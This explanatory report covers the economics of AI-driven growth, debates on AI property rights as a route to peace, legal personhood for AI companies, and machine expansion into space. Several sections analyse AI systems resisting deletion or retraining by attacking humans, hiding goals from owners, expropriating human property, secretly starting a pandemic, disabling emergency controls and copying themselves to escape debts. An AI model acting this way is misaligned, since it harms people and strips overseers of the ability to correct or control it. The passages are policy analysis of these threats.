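Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that capital's share could rise a long way without approaching 100%. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear. If savers want another 3%, each new machine must return more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Once the return drops below that, growth stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

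American manufacturing produces 48 cents a year per dollar of capital, which would clear the hurdle at first. Returns would probably fall eventually, as land, ore or sunlight ran short. That wouldn't necessarily help workers, who would keep a large share of income only if their labour stayed scarce and useful. If land became the bottleneck, the income would go to landowners, and Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to take a growing share in the very long run.

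*Dos Capital*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but disputes those premises. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will go on owning nearly all capital while AI systems do all the work and make the investment decisions. Mowshowitz expects the best returns to go to AI systems that someone has directed to seek them, and he thinks those systems would end up with almost everything if the law let them own property. His argument adds to the saving argument above the claim that machines would also be better investors. He also doubts that human property rights would survive such a change, even on paper.

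He is less worried about inequality itself. A person with 1,000 times today's wealth and no fear of disease has little reason to mind that somebody else owns a galaxy, as long as the owner can't turn wealth into political power. He concedes that this is a serious condition. He also warns that under markets alone, people with neither capital nor useful labour would starve however cheap goods became.

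### Taxes and transfers

In the saving example, a fairly small tax could eventually stop the human share of wealth from shrinking. If governments take 10% of everyone's returns and divide the money among humans, who save three-quarters of it as they do with their other income, the human share falls to one third and stays there. At that point, for every $100 of capital humans own, machine owners have $200. Humans earn $20, pay $2 in tax and receive $6, which leaves $24, and they save $18 of that. Machine owners earn $40, pay $4 and save the other $36. Both groups' wealth therefore grows by 18% a year. With a 20% tax, the human share would settle at three-quarters.

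Hanson also recommends taxing uploads and their copies instead of forbidding them, because total wealth would still grow faster with them than without them. He notes that such a tax would, awkwardly, take money from very poor copies and give it to comparatively rich humans.

In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion about compensation. They began with an ideal world in which everyone has perfect insurance against new technology. Anything that lets the economy produce more then makes everybody better off, because the insurance pays those whose jobs disappear. No such insurance exists, so governments would have to compensate those workers instead.

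Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), find that under plausible conditions taxes could compensate the losers without distorting the economy, even if machines came to dominate human labour. A land tax is the usual example of a non-distorting tax, since landowners can't respond by reducing the supply of land. The finding doesn't establish that governments would pay this compensation. Korinek and Stiglitz also warn that superhuman AI could lead to a "Malthusian destiny", in which the population grows until most of its members can barely survive.

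Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, but Economic Forces argues that workers would bear much of its cost during the transition. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax means investments must earn 5% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and the remaining workers become less productive and earn less. This is a good argument against relying on the tax while people still live mainly on wages. It weakens as wages disappear, and it leaves out what workers would gain if governments gave them the revenue.

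Several economists prefer to tax consumption, which doesn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be more efficient in a fully automated economy, but say that capital would still end up entirely concentrated. This is because machine owners who never consume, as in the saving example, would never pay the tax, while humans would pay it on everything they bought. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rule, which would target this difference directly. Mowshowitz objects that the rule could cause enormous waste, as owners destroyed resources just to comply, and that nobody could clearly separate spending from investment.

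Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax on capital, so the investor reinvests all returns in the other. If returns are 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after around eight years. If returns are 100%, this takes about seven months. Fast growth would therefore make it harder for a country to tax capital unless other countries do too, and a country that attracted investment with low taxes might soon outgrow the others.

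Governments would find it hardest to fund transfers if machines replaced many workers but cost almost as much as the workers did, because the economy would gain little to share out. Trammell thinks this could happen but is unlikely to last, because technology able to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow quickly. Imas worries more about a slow decline that never looks like an emergency. American telephone companies automated their operators' work gradually, from about 1920 to 1940, and many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs.

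The form of the payment affects how secure it is. Imas fears that people who live on a government cheque, with no labour to sell, would depend on whoever held power. He sees an advantage in giving everyone shares instead, because shareholders have a legal claim on what companies earn. The shares would have to be in the right companies, and the claim would protect people only as far as they could enforce it.

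## Would property rights for AIs protect humans?

Property rights for AI systems could protect humans by giving those systems more to lose from a conflict than they could gain. The idea is most plausible while neither side could be sure of winning and people still have something to sell. It becomes much less certain once machines can do every job. Humans could even end up worse off if every new copy of an AI received its own rights. No AI has held such rights, so the evidence consists of models and historical comparisons.

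### A game in which both sides attack

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, make the case with game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their owners don't share, and moderately powerful, meaning they could either win or lose a conflict with humans.

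Under present law, an AI system belongs to a company. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would support the company. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason to act before the company did.

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or changing its goals, and an AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

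| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

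The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumption that a surprise attack gives a large advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to fear.

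### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

A legislature could forbid companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals, much as cruelty laws protect animals, but a company could still make the AI work for it all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this situation, humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either attacks or obeys.

If humans exploit an obedient AI, the law in effect transfers 1,500 from them to the AI, which leaves the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. Neither side then has a reason to change strategy, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

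This peace is fragile. Let W be what humans would gain from an AI that didn't resist, if it had no rights, and let T be the amount the law transfers to the AI. Peace requires

T > 1,000 and W − T > 3,000

Both conditions can hold only if W is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if W is 3,999, no transfer works, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The promise is also hard to believe. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from such a right, so they will always be tempted to withdraw it. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a further reason to attack while they can still win.

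### From one battle to repeated trade

Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. Without courts, an ordinary sale is also a prisoner's dilemma, since a buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying. A court that makes the buyer pay removes the reason to cheat.

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary deals between humans and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. They don't propose a peace treaty, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. An AI would also need property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And it would need the right to sue people who harmed it (under tort law), or people could bargain by threatening to destroy it.

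Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, asks whether reputation could replace courts. Salib answers that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. It also wouldn't stop an AI's owner from emptying its cryptocurrency wallet.

In the model, each round of trade gives both sides 3, and they can trade again as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. If both expect to trade for longer than that, peace is the better choice. Humans would then have a selfish reason to keep honouring the AIs' rights.

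The model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each round's gain is worth δ times the one before, even endless trade is worth only

3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trading for ever is worth 3,000, and no number of extra rounds will make up the difference. More generally, peace pays when

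v / r > A

where v is the yearly gain from trade, A is the gain from a successful attack, and r is the yearly rate at which future gains lose value, including the risk that trade will end. If r is 5%, trade must bring in more than a twentieth of A every year.

Peace also requires trust, because the best response to an attack is still to attack. Let V be the total value of trade to the AIs, and q the chance they give to a human attack. By attacking, they expect 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q). By trading, they expect V(1 − q). Trade is better when

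q < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)

If V is 10,000, the AIs will keep trading unless they think a human attack is more than 83% likely. If V is 6,000, the limit is 50%, and if V is 5,001, it is 0.1%. So when trade is only slightly more profitable than war, even a slight suspicion is enough to end it. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would be giving up something valuable and AIs might take that as a sign of good faith.

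They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

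### If humans have nothing to sell

The argument weakens as v falls. Comparative advantage could keep human work useful to far more capable AIs, but only if human workers don't use up the resource the AIs are shortest of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it can pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses up the energy it needs, and its best option may be to seize the power supply.

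To discourage attacks, repeated trade must also have no known end. If both sides expect human work to become worthless in ten years, the remaining gains from trade shrink each year until attacking is more beneficial than trading. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack sooner.

Salib and Goldstein would try to delay that point by attaching duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or political influence, or hid how it used its computing power. They also suggest forbidding AIs to get better at certain tasks that humans still do best. This would preserve a reason to trade, but people would give up some of the cheaper goods and better medicine that more capable AIs could provide.

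Even without trade, the cost of war gives both sides a reason to compromise. Suppose the AIs have a probability p of winning, and war destroys a share d of all resources. They can expect p(1 − d) of today's resources from war, so they will prefer peace only if it gives them at least that much. The largest share that humans can keep is therefore

1 − p(1 − d)

In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of resources, so each would accept any split that gave it at least 40%.

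| AIs' chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | Largest share humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

Humans own nearly everything today, so even the first row would require them to give up a great deal unless trade made peace more valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest making war more destructive for AIs, for example with a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Raising the destruction from 1% to 20% would raise the human share in the last row from 2% to 21%. But somebody could trigger the system by mistake, and the AIs would have a strong reason to disable it before they attacked.

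### Owners who don't work

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that humans could be safe even if nobody wanted their labour. They would live on the returns from their capital. AIs would leave that capital alone because taking it would weaken everyone's confidence in property, including the AIs' own.

Assadi compares humans to Alaskans. Property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could easily take it by force. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because, after a seizure, nobody elsewhere would feel secure enough to invest. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from the policy.

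A simple calculation shows how strong this deterrent might be. Let humans own a share s of all wealth and AIs the rest. By taking everything humans have, the AIs gain s. But suppose this adds a probability x that they later lose their own property, which costs them x(1 − s) on average. Expropriation then doesn't pay if

x > s / (1 − s)

If humans own half of all wealth, AIs would be deterred from taking it only if they were certain to lose their own property as a result. If humans own 20%, an added risk of 25% is enough to deter them, and if humans own 1%, a risk of about 1% is enough. The calculation leaves out the damage to the economy, which would strengthen the deterrent in every case.

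Assadi's mechanism therefore protects humans best when they own little. Salib and Goldstein's mechanism works best while human labour is still valuable, which is likely to be earlier. Humans could be in the most danger between these two periods, when their labour is worth little but they still own much of what AIs want.

### Other rules AIs might adopt

Assadi accepts that AIs might replace today's property system if another one served them better and cost little to adopt. He considers three alternatives.

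A single superintelligent AI might have less reason to respect human property, because it would have no other owners to reassure. Assadi thinks such an AI could emerge only if AI software improved itself explosively. His personal estimate of the chance of that is 5–10%, partly because the supply of chips couldn't grow fast enough to help. Copying could also produce a single owner, without explosive self-improvement. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals are best treated as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. If copies of one model did most of the world's work, they might have little reason to fear each other after taking what humans owned.

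Another possibility is a system that grants property rights only to those who can coordinate better than any human. AIs might reveal their source code to prove that they will keep their promises, or jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between them. Assadi doubts that either would work perfectly. Neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access, and one side could hide a back door in the treaty bot. If AIs still had to judge each other by past behaviour, they would need a reputation for respecting property.

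He adds that very unequal parties already respect each other's property. Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but doesn't take his stock. But the comparison leaves out the police and courts, which protect the seller whatever Amazon wants. Humans would need institutions like these to keep protecting them.

The last alternative is property for AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi asks why AIs would divide themselves from humans this way, when mixed groups of humans and AIs could just as easily oppose other mixed groups. He warns that denying AIs rights would itself create that division, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. This is a reason to worry about laws that permanently exclude AIs from having rights.

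But the line between humans and AIs is also unusually clear. An AI that helps to dispossess humans can be sure that it isn't human, so it may have little fear of the precedent being used against it. In that case, x in the calculation above would be close to zero.

### When weaker owners lost their property

The history of the Cherokee shows how this can happen. By the 1820s many Cherokees had taken up settled farming, as American policy encouraged, and they had a written constitution and treaties with the federal government. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's state laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokees to leave.

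Assadi argues that this harmed Americans too, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and later wars were worse. But the settlers' property stayed fairly secure, and the American economy continued to grow. A society can evidently break its promises to one group of owners while keeping its promises to others.

Other conquerors, including the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors, did not seize everything, and some Indian royal families kept their lands under British rule until 1948. Assadi thinks total dispossession is most likely when two very unequal societies meet suddenly. His main example is Tasmania, where British colonists found no central authority to negotiate with, fought a brief war, and removed most of the Aboriginal survivors, whose descendants still live there. He concludes that humans would be safer if AIs joined the existing economy gradually. He may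 be right, but the Cherokees lost their land even after decades of dealing with the United States.

### Would freedom make AIs more honest?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) addresses deception as well as violence. An AI that its owner can retrain at any time has a reason to hide goals the owner wouldn't like. If it could own property, sign contracts and sue, it could pursue those goals openly and bargain for what it wanted. Barnett would combine these freedoms with some controls, and thinks humans would lose little from the freedoms if AIs turned out to share human goals, since such AIs could give their income to people.

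Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, compares this to giving burglars money so that they no longer need to sneak around. He argues that wherever the law sets a limit, an AI that could gain by crossing it will look for ways to do so. He imagines an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people it worked with, and that would have a 40% chance of getting caught if it started one.

Suppose the AI would lose everything if caught. Its expected wealth after releasing the disease is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its current wealth, so the crime is profitable on average. Giving the AI more property wouldn't change this, because the gain and the loss both grow with its wealth. Property is a better deterrent when the gain is fixed. With the same 40% risk of being caught, a $1 million theft stops being profitable on average once the AI owns more than $1.5 million.

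Barnett replies that people with very different values usually live together in peace because the law makes cooperation worthwhile. He thinks even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would do better by buying and manufacturing them than by stealing, as long as its abilities were roughly human. Byrnes answers that people also obey rules because they want to fit in, and AIs may have no such desire. Barnett's argument is most convincing for crimes that the authorities would probably detect. They might not detect the crime if an AI secretly started a pandemic, and a single AI would be enough to start one.

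### Can a court punish an AI?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a related problem in June 2026, responding to Argentine President Milei's plan for "non-human" corporations. Swissinfo's *Milei defende IA desregulada após alerta de historiador Harari* reports his warning that legal personality would give AIs a master key to financial, economic and political systems. According to MDZ's *Un filósofo israelí cuestionó que Javier Milei le dé personalidad jurídica*, he expects AI companies to excel at finding legal loopholes. He argues that prison, the ultimate deterrent for human executives, would not deter them, and that an AI running a company might do anything to avoid bankruptcy because it would be like death.

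Harari also warned that people could end up ruled by non-human corporations. Río Negro's *«No es el Día del Juicio de Terminator»* quotes his remark that Milei hoped to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam but risked making it a new Batavia. Batavia, now Jakarta, was the colonial port from which the Dutch East India Company governed people for profit.

Milei answered that legal personality would make AI companies easier to control. According to Daily Maverick, he meant that the authorities could monitor, fine, disable, decertify or dissolve them, or seize their assets. ABC Color's *Milei entra en una disputa con Harari por su defensa* (2026) reports that he also argued that if these companies are more dangerous than human ones, the case for bringing them inside the legal system is stronger. He expected AI to produce many small companies rather than a few dominant ones.

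Harari's point about bankruptcy partly supports Milei, because an AI that would do anything to avoid losing its company should also respond to fines. But a company can't pay more than it has, so no fine can deter a company that owns $10,000 from a fraud worth $100,000. Fear of prison may still deter human managers in that position, but it would not deter an AI. Governments could require AI companies to hold more capital or buy insurance, though this would be hardest on the small companies that Milei hopes for.

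Dissolving a company doesn't delete the program that ran it, and a copy could be running another company the next day. To stop the program, the authorities would have to disable every copy. Legal personality adds little protection when an AI has a known owner, because a court can already fine the owner. It helps more when nobody owns the AI, because victims could at least sue the AI itself.

### Institutions that no longer need people

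Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power as AI spreads, even without any crime or attack. They argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders lose less by ignoring what people want. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might keep their votes and property on paper while both became worth less.

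Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. This suggests that existing strong institutions can survive such a change, but Norway still needed its citizens' labor.

Assadi's deterrent is weaker against slow losses. If taxes and fees reduced what humans own by 3% a year, after counting everything they earn and spend, they would have less than 5% of it left after a century, although nobody had seized anything. AIs that owned property would probably resist a general tax, because they would pay it too. They would have less reason to resist a tax on farmland or housing, which would fall mostly on humans.

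AIs with property could also pay for lobbyists and lawyers. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, but point out that foreign companies hold property securely in many countries where they have no vote. But those companies have powerful governments and investors behind them, and trading partners that need their business. Humans who depended on capital alone might have none of these.

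### Which copy is the owner?

The law usually assumes that an owner is one person with one body. Suppose someone makes an exact copy of an AI that has $1,000. Both AIs remember earning the money and know the key to the wallet. Salib and Goldstein leave open how the law should decide what counts as one AI, but there are at least three possible answers.

| Legal owner | Effect of making a copy | Main difficulty |
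|---|---|---|
| Each running copy | Creates a new owner | Courts can't tell from memory or keys which copy earned the money |
| All copies of a model together | Creates no new owner | One copy's debts fall on all the others |
| A registered body, like a company | Creates no new owner | The register must show which copies may act for it |

If each running copy is a separate owner, an AI could use copying to escape debts. It could borrow money, let a copy spend it on something hard to trace, and then shut itself down. Joint ownership by all copies avoids this but would be unworkable for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloaded them could create another co-owner. It would also be unclear whether a retrained version was still the same owner.

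A registered body is probably the most practical choice of owner. Company law already separates the owner of an asset from the people who act for that owner, and copies could come and go like employees. This would settle who has title, but individual copies would have no property of their own, which would be a serious objection if each copy had interests that deserved protection.

Ordinary property is useful here because copying an owner doesn't copy what it owns. If an AI with $1,000 is copied, the two AIs still have $1,000 between them. Rights that go to each individual differ because every copy adds another claim.

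Suppose a country divides $10 billion a year equally among 10 million people, so each receives $1,000. If digital minds have the same right and one of them makes 990 million copies of itself, about a billion recipients get $10 each, and the copies take 99% of the money. If keeping a copy costs less than $10 a year, its owner still has a reason to make more. Votes would be even easier to capture, since 11 million copies could outvote everyone else.

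### Limits on reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that human societies can let people have as many children as they like and still help support every child because people reproduce slowly. Software can multiply so fast that the same policies would exhaust any budget. A society with digital minds would therefore have to regulate the creation of new minds or limit what each new one can claim.

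Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, mainly to preserve peace. AIs that could copy themselves without oversight might soon outnumber humans many times over. If the copies coordinated closely, they might no longer gain enough from trading with humans to prefer it to attacking them. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad rights to privacy and self-improvement for similar reasons.

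One possible limit would require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough money to run it indefinitely. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, or $8,760 a year, and investments return 5% a year, the fund would need $175,200. An AI that saved $1 an hour and earned the same 5% would need about 14 years to pay for one copy, compared with about three weeks in the earlier example, where starting a copy cost $500.

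The rule would greatly slow reproduction for AIs with ordinary incomes but not for rich ones. An AI that owned $1 billion could pay for more than 5,000 copies at once. It could also buy robots and factories without making copies, so limits on reproduction wouldn't stop it from accumulating wealth.

Any limit on copying would also favour AIs that evaded it, because a few that copied themselves in a country without one could outgrow those that obeyed. Governments would need to know what was running in large data centres everywhere, including those that AIs owned. A strong right to private property could make that inspection harder, so Salib and Goldstein would make disclosure a condition of owning anything.

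## How could machines expand into space?

Machines could settle space far more easily than people, because they need no air or food and can be switched off during long journeys. Known physics seems to allow them to reach other galaxies, using the material of one small planet and a few hours of the Sun's output. But this would require machines that can rebuild their industry from bare rock, and nobody has built such machines. So far companies have put only a few AI chips into orbit, although one now has permission to launch a million data-centre satellites.

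### Why space suits machines

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26. If an economy doubled its energy use every year, after about 13 years it would need more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 44 it would need the Sun's entire output. A population that can live in space could therefore grow far larger than one that can't, even if it took nothing from Earth.

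People could live in space too, but they and their life support weigh much more than small machines. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, note that a starship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. Accelerating even 1,000 tonnes to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10^22 joules, more than 20 years of humanity's energy use. A 30-gram machine needs about 4 × 10^14 joules, which a large power station generates in five days. Both figures leave out the fuel for slowing down. Minds stored as data add almost no weight. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that storing the connections in a human brain would take 100 terabytes, which DNA could hold in less than a microgram.

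Long journeys are also easier for machines because they could stay switched off on the way, although they would still have to function on arrival. At half the speed of light, a probe would take over eight years to reach the nearest star and about five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

A digital mind can travel as a signal to any place that has a receiver. Sending a 1,000-gigabyte model at a million bits per second would take about three months, plus 4.2 years for the signal to reach the nearest star. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* mentions "teleporting" to other civilisations in passing. But a machine must first make the slow journey and build the receiver, so sending minds as data speeds up travel between settled places but not expansion to new ones.

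### Orbital computing in late 2026

The closest thing today to machines expanding into space is the orbital data centre. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to a million data centre satellites, over objections from Amazon's Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX, quoted in an FCC public notice (2026), called the system a "first step" towards a Kardashev II civilisation, one that uses the full power of its star.

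Each satellite in SpaceX's planned constellation could generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would produce up to 250 gigawatts, less than a millionth of a billionth of the Sun's output. That could run 400 million digital minds at 625 watts each, the figure that follows from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

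IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) sets out the conditions of the approval. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. It also needs further approval of its plans for avoiding debris before it can go above 600 kilometres. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would then have to add about 685 satellites a day for two years. According to a Reuters report carried in HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026), only about 17,000 satellites exist now, and operators sometimes ask for more than they intend to launch.

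Solar panels in orbit get nearly constant sunlight, and Google says they can generate up to eight times as much power as on the ground. Getting rid of heat is harder. A perfect radiator at 60 °C sheds about 700 watts per square metre of surface. New Atlas reports that each Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators, which could shed about 150 kilowatts at that temperature. They would have to run at slightly over 100 °C to shed the full 250 kilowatts.

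Existing tests are much smaller. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a satellite carrying four of its AI chips. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. The start-up Starcloud put an NVIDIA H100 into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. Another start-up, Orbital, plans a test in April 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*. Elon Musk says SpaceX will launch a version of NVIDIA's Rubin hardware in the last quarter of 2027 and reach "significant scale" in 2028, according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026).

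SpaceX has been more cautious with investors, warning them that its orbital computing plans are unproven and may never become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Satellite Today (2026). Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge builds small computers for satellites, says computing in orbit still costs far more than on the ground. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, adds a political reason for interest in orbital computing, since voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres that month.

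Every chip, panel and rocket in these plans comes from Earth, and companies own all of them. Orbital data centres could ease the competition for land and water, but they would fail within years if people stopped replacing them. Machines in space would have to make nearly all their own parts to expand independently.

### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assume that this problem has been solved. They ask what known physics would allow a future civilisation to do if people can learn to imitate anything found in nature and automate any task.

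Their first step is to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun. The material comes from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Thin mirrors on struts would need less material.

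Robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg make four assumptions about what follows:

- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy
- a tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- each load takes five years to become working collectors in orbit.

Sunlight at Mercury carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of solar collectors yields 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts is used to lift material off the planet. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape, so 33 kilograms leave every second. In five years, that provides enough usable material for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which then supply the power to lift far more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be fully dismantled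 after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Covering the whole sphere takes about 55 doublings from the first square kilometre, or one every seven months. At Binder's slower estimate for an automated economy on Earth, 1.2 years per doubling, it would take 66 years. The result depends far more on the assumption that energy is the only bottleneck, so that mines, factories and robots multiply as fast as the power supply. The objections to self-replicating factories all apply here.

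A complete swarm would also leave Earth in the dark, because Mercury's orbit lies inside Earth's. Plants would die even if the machines never touched the planet. Whoever controlled the swarm could prevent this if they wanted to, and would lose little sunlight by doing so. At any moment only about one collector in 70,000 would be between Earth and the Sun, and those could turn edge-on as they passed.

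### Six hours of sunlight

The next step is to launch self-replicating probes at other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams. They reason from nature, where an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak. They also give results for a 500-tonne replicator, the size of a design that Freitas published in 1980.

Electromagnetic guns near the Sun would launch the probes, so each would carry only the fuel it needed to slow down. Rearranged, the rocket equation gives the launch mass:

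m0 = m1 · exp[artanh(v/c) / u]

Here m1 is the mass that arrives, v is the probe's speed, c is the speed of light, and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For nuclear fission, u is 0.0397. A fission probe travelling at half the speed of light must therefore weigh about a million times as much as the replicator it delivers. That is roughly 31 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35.

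| Fuel for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed, 30-gram replicator | Solar output needed, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

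The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion row. Each probe needs 9 × 10^20 joules, so sending two to each target galaxy, or 1.52 billion probes in all, takes 1.37 × 10^30 joules. If the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the guns waste half of that, 6.3 × 10^25 watts reach the probes. At that power, supplying the energy for every launch would take 21,600 seconds, or six hours. The journeys would take up to billions of years, and the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies permanently out of reach. On arrival, each probe would build a new swarm and send copies to the other stars in its galaxy.

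Armstrong and Sandberg consider fuel efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. They assume that a fission rocket extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available. At 50%, the launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes, and the energy needed would rise from half an hour of sunlight to about two days, which is still very little by cosmic standards.

Dust is more serious. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

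R = exp(d · A · ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of grains large enough to destroy it. For the fastest probes R is about 31, so Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 to each galaxy. Because ρ is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise R to about 700 trillion. A wider probe would have the same effect. Their figure assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre, and at the density of water a 5-kilogram probe that thin would be 50 metres long.

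The dust calculation leaves out radiation damage from single hydrogen atoms. At these speeds, the thin gas between galaxies would deliver very roughly 100 gray a year to an unshielded chip, and radiation-hardened chips survive a thousand gray or more. A probe would need good shielding or constant self-repair to last millions of years, which makes a 30-gram replicator less plausible. Travel to nearby stars is much more likely to succeed because the doses and distances are much smaller.

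### Competition at the frontier

Expansion into space can't stay exponential. A population spreading in all directions at a constant speed controls a volume that grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of spreading, it needs another 260 years to double that volume, and after a million years, it needs another 260,000. Once settlers have used the resources they hold, they must reach new places before they can grow further.

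Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what sort of settler would win that race. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources, and launch more seeds. An oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. The expected number of new colonies from each old one is

G = N / A

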